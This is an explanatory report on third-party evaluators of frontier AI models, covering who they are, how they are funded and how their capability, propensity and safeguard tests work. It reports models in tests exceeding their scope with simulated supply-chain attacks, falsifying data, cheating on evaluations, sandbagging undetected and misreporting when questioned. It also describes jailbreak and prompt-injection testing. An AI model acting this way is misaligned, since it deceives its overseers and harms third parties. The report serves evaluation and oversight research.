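# Third-party evaluators of frontier AI models: who they are, what they test, and how one evaluator's failure affects several developers

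## What a third-party evaluator is, and who the evaluators are

A third-party evaluator of frontier AI models is an organisation, separate from the company that built a model, that tests the model or examines the company's claims about the model's safety. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train and release them, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An evaluator may measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or carry out AI research without help. It may also study how the model tends to behave when nobody checks each step. Much of this work happens before release, sometimes on versions the public never gets to use.

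Developers test their own models as well. The usual argument for outside testing is that a developer knows the most about its model and also has the most to gain from releasing it. Companies have been the public's main source of information about the technology and its risks, KSL reported in November 2026, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Outside testing therefore happens mostly by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, Reuters reported in October 2026, and their choices overlap a good deal. The overlap became a public matter in the summer of 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the open internet from test environments set up by a single firm, Irregular, according to the Globes article *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*.

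### Terms

An evaluation runs inside a test environment, which consists of the machines, the network settings, the instructions to the model and the scoring. Containment means keeping the model's actions inside that environment. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must prove it got into a simulated system by finding a hidden piece of text (the flag). A cyber range is a larger setup that simulates a computer network for practising or measuring attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on each.

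Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes some simulations in which the firm builds whole imitation companies from patterns seen in real attacks and gives the model an objective that takes several stages to reach. Before a release, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other model for comparison, and it usually has 48 to 72 hours to do so.

A released model normally comes with filters that block misuse. A tester who asks such a model to attack a server may learn that it refuses, but little about what would happen if someone got around the refusal. Developers therefore give evaluators a reduced-safeguard configuration, which is the same model without the filters and is more dangerous than the released version. Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that labs deliberately switch off safeguards in cyber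 tests to measure raw capability.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards at release, and the developer can revise it later. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later, adding among other things that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Developers also name many of their outside evaluators in system cards. A card that Anthropic issued in February 2026 has separate headings for external testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Apollo Research and Andon Labs. A risk report is a longer argument about how dangerous the developer's models are, and outsiders may review it.

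### Evaluation and its neighbours

Third-party evaluation differs from internal testing in who runs the test, who looks at the raw output and who decides what it means. The two can look identical in a written report. In the biology chapter of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI lists tests on protein binding and on designing DNA sequences, then covers the external evaluators, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), under separate headings. The subject matter is much the same throughout.

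Both developers and third-party evaluators can use red-teaming. A red team tries to make a system misbehave or to get past its protections, so one success is a finding, whereas an evaluation in the narrower sense tries to measure how often or how well a model does something. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm, does adversarial testing of leading models before release, according to Semafor. Red teams can also target systems other than models. In March 2026, a staff member of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, according to *Updates*, METR's list of publications. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI in October. Both exercises uncovered vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel.

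Reviewing a risk report may not involve any new tests of the model. The reviewer reads the developer's argument, checks it against whatever evidence the developer is willing to share, and gives an opinion on whether the conclusion follows. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic documents between October 2025 and November 2026. For the last one, KSL reported, METR read both the public risk report and a private version, along with other nonpublic data. It concluded that the public report understated how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, which no benchmark score would have revealed. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has described assessing such arguments as part of METR's role. She says the arguments are getting more complex and increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards.

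The remaining term, "audit", is the one journalists and politicians use most readily, but it fits worst. An audit compares something with a standard fixed in advance, and the auditor needs enough access to reach a verdict and some right or duty to report it. The field's first evaluations were far from meeting these conditions.

### The 2023 pilots

In 2022, Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the group that became METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The group was then called ARC Evals and was a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for signs of dangerous autonomy. That September it announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it took the name METR.

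OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that ARC had early access to several versions of the model but could not fine-tune it (train it further on examples of ARC's choosing). ARC also did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

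METR later said that nobody should regard it as having audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release. METR also said that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and that it would be glad to see governments or other organisations act as auditors.

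METR now publishes summaries of its pre-release tests, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Most of a fixed standard for evaluations is still missing, but some parts exist. METR's *Careers* page says it contributed to two standards for evaluation methodology, STREAM and AEF-1, and its *February 2026 progress report* says it helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum.

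STREAM gives some idea of how checking against a standard would work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, fully or in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any single test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23. These scores measure disclosure, so a developer could meet every criterion and the model might still be too dangerous to release. Even a full audit against STREAM would establish only whether readers have the information they need to judge.

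### Who pays METR and Irregular

METR and Irregular are the two private evaluators whose finances are best known, and they live on quite different money.

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, gave METR its first institutional-scale funding. Other supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, pooled philanthropic funds, wealthy individuals, and UK AISI, which is itself a government evaluator. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. That is a lot of money for an organization that The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, described in April 2026 as an obscure nonprofit of 30 people.

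METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no compensation for assessing their risks. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure and bill model use. On its home page, METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The Indian Express describes the arrangement as computing credits in exchange for help with testing. METR therefore receives something of value from developers, even though it takes no fees. Whether the tokens, or the wish to keep access, could soften its judgements is a separate question.

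Irregular is a company with customers and investors. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's models*, they went to executives at the leading labs that year and offered to help with their hardest security problems before charging anything. They then won contracts, including one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed himself. Calcalist reported in *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* that the company had taken in millions of dollars in revenue by September 2025, and the founders said some of it came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular became profitable in 2025.

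Irregular's capital comes from venture investors. The $80 million it announced in September 2025 came in two rounds a few weeks apart. Sequoia put $30 million into the first. It also joined the second, of about $50 million, with Redpoint, Swish Ventures and individual investors led by Assaf Rappaport, a co-founder of the security company Wiz. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, classes the money as seed and Series A funding, the earliest stages of venture finance. Globes, in a Hebrew-language profile of August 2026, put the company's valuation at that time at about $450 million. In September 2026 it reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. That round had not closed, and the amount could still change.

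Globes lists Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as customers, and governments, including the UK's, also pay the company. Accounts differ on when some of the developers became customers. Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", which suggests this was recent. But the founders had claimed revenue from OpenAI a year earlier, and The Information had already reported, when the company was two years old, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired it. Nevo may have meant larger contracts.

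Less is publicly known about how the other private evaluators make their money. Reuters describes SecureBio as a nonprofit. It reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it was working on an arrangement for Faculty to evaluate models, test them with adversarial attacks and assess whether they behave as intended.

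### Borderline cases

UK AISI and US CAISI are taxpayer-funded public bodies. They are outside the developer and do not depend on its fees, so they meet the definition of a third-party evaluator more easily than Irregular does. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic adviser, notes that their testing is voluntary and contrasts them with the EU AI Office, which it describes as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, from August 2026.

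UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's protection against cyber misuse. OpenAI then said that it had dealt with a weakness and that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to run the tests that would have verified the final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word. That slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI had brought in outside red-teamers, but they worked on a campaign that OpenAI ran, while UK AISI, which had no commercial tie, could not verify the result. A government institute working under a voluntary agreement is a publicly funded third-party evaluator, not a regulator. Its position at the end of a test can be close to that of ARC in 2023, which also could not check the version that shipped.

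A firm that sells the developer other services is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) mentions defensive systems and security tools alongside testing, and Nevo told Globes that Irregular was improving models' defensive capabilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". It has also written a white paper with Anthropic on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. This work doesn't make Irregular part of the developer. But a firm that helps train a model to resist attack, and then measures how well the model resists, is partly assessing its own work, so it is hard to call it a third party for that measurement. The label should probably apply to a particular piece of work rather than to the whole organisation. It clearly fits an Irregular test of whether a new model can attack a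 simulated network, but not an Irregular test of a defence that Irregular helped to build.

Research groups, like security firms, can have commercial ties to AI developers. Epoch AI is a research group that makes benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and tracks AI progress. In *Support us*, it explains that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but that it also has funding from and contracts with organisations that work on AI or are affected by it, including large AI companies such as Google. It created a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. By the same approach, Epoch counts as an outside evaluator when it runs a model on its tests and publishes a score, and as a supplier when it builds a test with a developer.

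In the last kind of case, an outsider writes the test and the developer runs it. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that developers report variations of it in different ways. Another example is Irregular's SOLVE, a framework for scoring cyber tests. Anthropic used it to vet the cyber risks of Claude 4, according to an Irregular press release, and the UK government uses it too.

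When a developer runs a test that an outsider wrote, this is outside test design, and it should not count as third-party evaluation. The test's author may not know which version of the model the developer used, how many attempts it allowed, or whether it changed the questions. If two developers alter the same test in different ways, their scores are not comparable even with each other. An outside author still lends the test some credibility, and a good test is better than a bad one whoever runs it. A more demanding arrangement came in October 2025, when METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's safety experiments on its gpt-oss models and published its recommendations and what OpenAI did about them. OpenAI ran the experiments, so the results were internal, but the judgement of the methods was external and public.

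### The evaluators by specialty

The two government institutes cover several subjects, while developers use most private evaluators mainly for one. METR's subject is autonomy and loss of control, meaning how much a model can do on its own and whether developers could detect and stop it if it acted against their wishes. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A mirror of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cites METR's testing only on the automation of AI research.

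Irregular tests offensive cyber ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups its results into network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. UK AISI tests both cyber ability and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably follows its intended goals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants at a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research has run similar tests, for instance measuring how often GPT-6 Astra falsified data, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

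A dash marks missing information.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Specialty | Who pays | Developers it has tested for | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (formerly ARC Evals) | Nonprofit, US | Autonomy, loss of control, review of risk reports | Donors, including UK AISI; a small EU contract; free access and tokens from developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta; earlier pilot work with Amazon | METR |
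| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Company with venture investors, Israel | Offensive cyber ability | Developers and governments, as customers; investors | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Globes, Calcalist |
| Gray Swan | Company, US | Adversarial testing | – | Several leading developers | Semafor |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology, review of risk reports | – | Anthropic, OpenAI | Reuters, OpenAI |
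| Apollo Research | Private organisation | Alignment, including deception | – | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, Futurum |
| Andon Labs | Private organisation | Model behaviour | – | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Faculty | Company, owned by Accenture | Evaluation, adversarial testing, alignment | – | Anthropic (arrangement in preparation) | Reuters |
| UK AISI | Government institute | Cyber, safeguards, alignment | UK government | Anthropic, OpenAI | Souly and colleagues, Transformer |
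| US CAISI | Government institute | Biology, among other subjects | US government | OpenAI and others | OpenAI, Transformer |

The nine organisations do not all compete for the same work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all used METR for autonomy and Irregular for cyber attack. SecureBio and US CAISI cover biology. In alignment, Apollo Research and UK AISI have each tested recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that wants an outside test in one of these fields has perhaps one to three established evaluators to choose from, and its competitors are choosing from the same ones.

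The table records which evaluators have worked for which developers, but not how much work each did. Two evaluators under the same heading may test quite different things, and a developer may well use others that it never names. The effect of sharing an evaluator also depends on the kind of work. SecureBio's opinion of a chapter in Anthropic's risk report concerns only Anthropic, so a mistake in it would not affect other developers. When Irregular builds a simulated company and runs several developers' models through it, any flaw in the simulation affects all of them. Industry executives made this point to Calcalist in August 2026, describing Irregular as a key infrastructure provider whose failures can affect several AI companies at once. Globes, in its profile the same month, wrote that knowledge of what the newest models could do had long stayed within conversations among five labs and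 three governments.

The evaluators also rely on one another. UK AISI donates to METR and partners with it, and the UK government is a customer of Irregular and uses its scoring framework. A developer that consults both Irregular and a UK government body may therefore get two opinions based partly on the same tools, though it is unclear how much UK AISI itself relies on Irregular's work.

A shortage of qualified researchers, rather than of money, seems to keep the number of evaluators down. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the sums it has raised. The labs want to hire the same people who can judge their safety arguments, so METR has to compete with the labs on pay. Irregular doubled in size in a year and still had only about 50 employees in September 2026. Trust is probably a second constraint, because giving another evaluator access to an unreleased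 model creates another way for that access to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

By October 2026 Anthropic was in talks with other potential evaluators, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts open AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's agents had attacked it during a test in July. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage.

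## What the evaluators test, and what a result means

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators measure three things about a model. A capability test measures what the model can do when it tries. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it attacks a computer unrelated to its task. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around the model stop people from misusing or hijacking it.

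Capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards can vary independently. A model may be able to take over a company's network but almost never do so unasked, and the filters in the released product may stop most customers from getting it to try. Evaluators also need different versions of the model for different tests. They measure capability on a version with reduced safeguards. They test safeguards with all the filters on, or with some switched off so that they can attack the others separately. They try to test propensity in conditions as close as possible to ordinary use, which are hard to simulate.

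Safeguard testing alternates between attacks by the evaluator and repairs by the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a campaign UK AISI began in May 2025 to test OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the protections whatever the harmful question is. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. When they found a way through, OpenAI strengthened the protections and they tried again. They produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Towards the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, and UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A campaign like this produces a list of faults and a rough idea of how hard the next one would be to find, but it can't establish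 that none remain.

Some safeguard tests do produce a score. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks, which planted malicious instructions in material the model reads while it works. OpenAI reported an estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time.

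### One evaluation from start to finish

Irregular has described a capability test of whether a model could help a malicious employee reach data he has no right to see. The firm chose this threat because it and the developers it works with thought companies should worry about it.

Irregular then built an imitation company with machines, private keys and a database of sensitive records. It gave the company a made-up name. Irregular usually checks that no real company or website has the same name.

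The instructions gave the model its objective and the target's name and internal addresses. The model then had to explore the company's systems, find and use the keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The evaluator chooses how much the instructions reveal, and this affects the score. A model that already has the addresses can skip a search that a real intruder might have to make.

The evaluator then repeats the test, because a model does not act the same way every time and a single success or failure could be luck. Irregular runs thousands of simulations and varies their parameters to cover different threats. It also runs a second model as a baseline, because a success rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the new model got the data in 40% of runs. If a model already on the market managed 38% in the same environment, the release would probably add little risk of this kind,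 but if it managed 5%, the release would add a lot. The comparison works only if both models had the same instructions, tools and budget.

Scoring can be automatic when the task is to find a flag or extract a set of records. Someone still has to check how the model reached the result, which is the slow part. Irregular says the logs are too long for people to review unaided, although human review remains necessary. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much, because it labels most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test as an attack.

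Irregular's usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, presumably with the environment already built. Simulations can run in parallel, but a person who read for 72 hours without a break would have just over four minutes for each of 1,000 logs, and a log can run to hundreds of turns. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, warns that pressure to move fast may make it hard for outside evaluators to do the checks needed for reliable results. According to its blog, AISI has since released one tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and another that helps evaluators decide which parts of a log to read closely.

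### Cyber: the UK AISI range

Capture-the-flag exercises mostly test one skill at a time. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for the Anthropic model on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. An attack on a real company requires combining many such skills, so the institute built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

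UK AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. That version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

Ten attempts are a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance more than a third of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The April version could not complete it, and the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

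How OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranks against Mythos Preview depends on the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert-level narrow tasks, just ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 was slightly behind, with 2 completions in 10 attempts, though UK AISI put that figure at 3 in 10 in May. Neither gap is large enough to establish which model is better at hacking.

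Completing one of UK AISI's ranges is also limited evidence of what a model could do in a real attack, because the ranges have no active defenders, don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and give the model network access from the start. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute plans to add defences to its ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

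### Behaviour that nobody requested

In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra's propensities, based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. In the test, Astra gets a very difficult cybersecurity challenge in which previous attempts have failed and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other language models simulate the whole scenario by writing the response to everything Astra does. In some runs Astra left the challenge and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target through software it depends on. It invented identities to deceive the simulated developers of that software.

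*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra's system card gives a lower figure, 12% (60 of 499 runs), probably because it used a different version of the simulation or counted differently. The wording of the instructions made a much bigger difference. In the runs behind the 12% figure, the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds. When UK AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the attacks occurred in 2 of 500 runs.

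UK AISI looked at a subset of runs that were more likely to bring out the behaviour. In all of them, Astra's written reasoning addressed what was in scope, so Astra had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

OpenAI's own tests put the same two models in the opposite order. In one of them, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and planted a second flag in a neighbouring system that was not part of the assignment. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the neighbouring system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. So Astra looks much safer than Sol in the planted-flag test, but more dangerous when an internet connection appears to be open. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training,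 and Astra may have learned a restraint that covers one case better than the other, but that is a guess. Because misbehaviour can vary this much between situations, a reported rate means little without a description of the situation that produced it.

Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and sabotage in six environments. In one, Astra worked on a simulated study of AI welfare and falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 runs for Sol. Apollo also ran 20,000 simulations in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. But when Apollo questioned Astra about the labels it had falsified, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

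Critics often object that propensity tests are contrived. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. He described closing off a model's options until the best one left was harmful, but pointed out that the model could still recognise the harm and accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the researchers had always presented the study as a stress test, not as normal use. That seems a fair defence, but it also limits the study's conclusions, because a stress test can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary work.

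In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's own tests targeted real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports the institute's view that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But difficulty was only part of the explanation, because some of the agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

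### Biology

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot have someone make a dangerous pathogen to see whether the model helps, so biological tests measure only parts of the problem. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions, and a high score indicates that a model has knowledge that could be useful in a laboratory. A person with that help would still need equipment, materials and practical skill to succeed. In its latest known work, the review for Anthropic's risk report, SecureBio assessed the argument that Anthropic builds on this kind of evidence.

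UK AISI published two studies of specialised biological AI on 26 October 2026. One tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. This capability matters for safeguards because restricting access to a tool achieves little if an agent can recreate it from a paper. The other study tested a safeguard for protein models whose weights anyone can download. Some developers of these models could leave dangerous data out of the training. UK AISI found that this filtering works and is selective but may not survive fine-tuning. The safeguard could therefore pass a test at release and fail after a user trains the model further.

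### Measuring autonomy in human hours

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

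P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The hours are human hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running.

To locate *h* accurately, an evaluator needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve stays high across the range of the data, and *h* could be almost any length above that of the longest task. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. UK AISI has the same problem with its cyber horizons, which use an 80% success rate, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. The later Mythos Preview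 solved all six every time. UK AISI rightly interprets its horizons narrowly. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given a fixed token budget and tasks similar to those in its set.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

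An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails four times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. If the evaluator throws the cheating runs away, it is 2 in 6, or 33%. If cheating counts as success, it is 6 in 10, or 60%, and only then does the model pass the 50% mark on this task. When the same thing happens on many of the longest tasks, the whole curve moves. For GPT-5.6 Sol the results were:

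| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the figure assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well as in its other runs |
| As success | over 270 hours | – | Exploiting the test is as good as doing the task |

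The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven full-time working weeks. The interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

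None of the assumptions in the last column is quite believable. A model that cheats might have been able to do the work, so counting every such run as a failure can understate its ability. Discarding the runs would mislead if the model cheated mainly where it was stuck, rather than at random. Breaking a test is a real skill, and it matters for a model that might one day try to get round its controls, but it isn't the software skill that METR set out to measure. METR's standard rule makes sense for someone deciding what work to hand over to the model, because a faked result is no use to them. The higher figures are also relevant to someone worried about the most the model could do.

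METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion mattered most for the release, and METR based it on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, not on the horizon.

Any scoring rule also depends on detecting cheating, because an evaluator who misses it will unknowingly count it as success. UK AISI studied cheating in its cyber tests, running each of five models 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. UK AISI used a language model to search the records, and treats its rates as lower bounds because that monitor may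 miss cases. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published an enlarged version of its horizon measurements, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called the paper about it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which is a fair summary of the problem. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about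 a working week, and that the length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on tasks whose answers couldn't be checked automatically. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on coding tasks therefore doesn't mean that a developer can give a model any week of a researcher's work.

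Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tasks a machine can mark. This explanation fits METR's own finding about judgement. However, he uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less.

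METR had the same difficulty when it reviewed Anthropic in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and could overstate the real gain. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

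### Why a poor score may not prove inability

The simplest reason a result can understate a model's ability is a small token budget. UK AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap. Anyone who saw only the capped result could have mistaken the effect of the cap for a limit of the model. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached that limit.

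The instructions and the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) can also lower a model's score, and UK AISI uses a simple scaffold for its narrow tasks. A model may also fail at a step that the test wasn't meant to measure. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial systems, so the result gave no evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

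Human testers can give up too early for much the same reasons. When US CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found two security flaws that it first thought an attacker could not use. On further analysis, it combined them with another weakness, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, the product would have looked considerably safer. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

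A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations and found that it could do so without its monitors noticing. Whether Astra would sandbag without being told to is a separate question of propensity, which is hard to answer because successful sandbagging looks the same as inability.

### Why good behaviour may not prove safety

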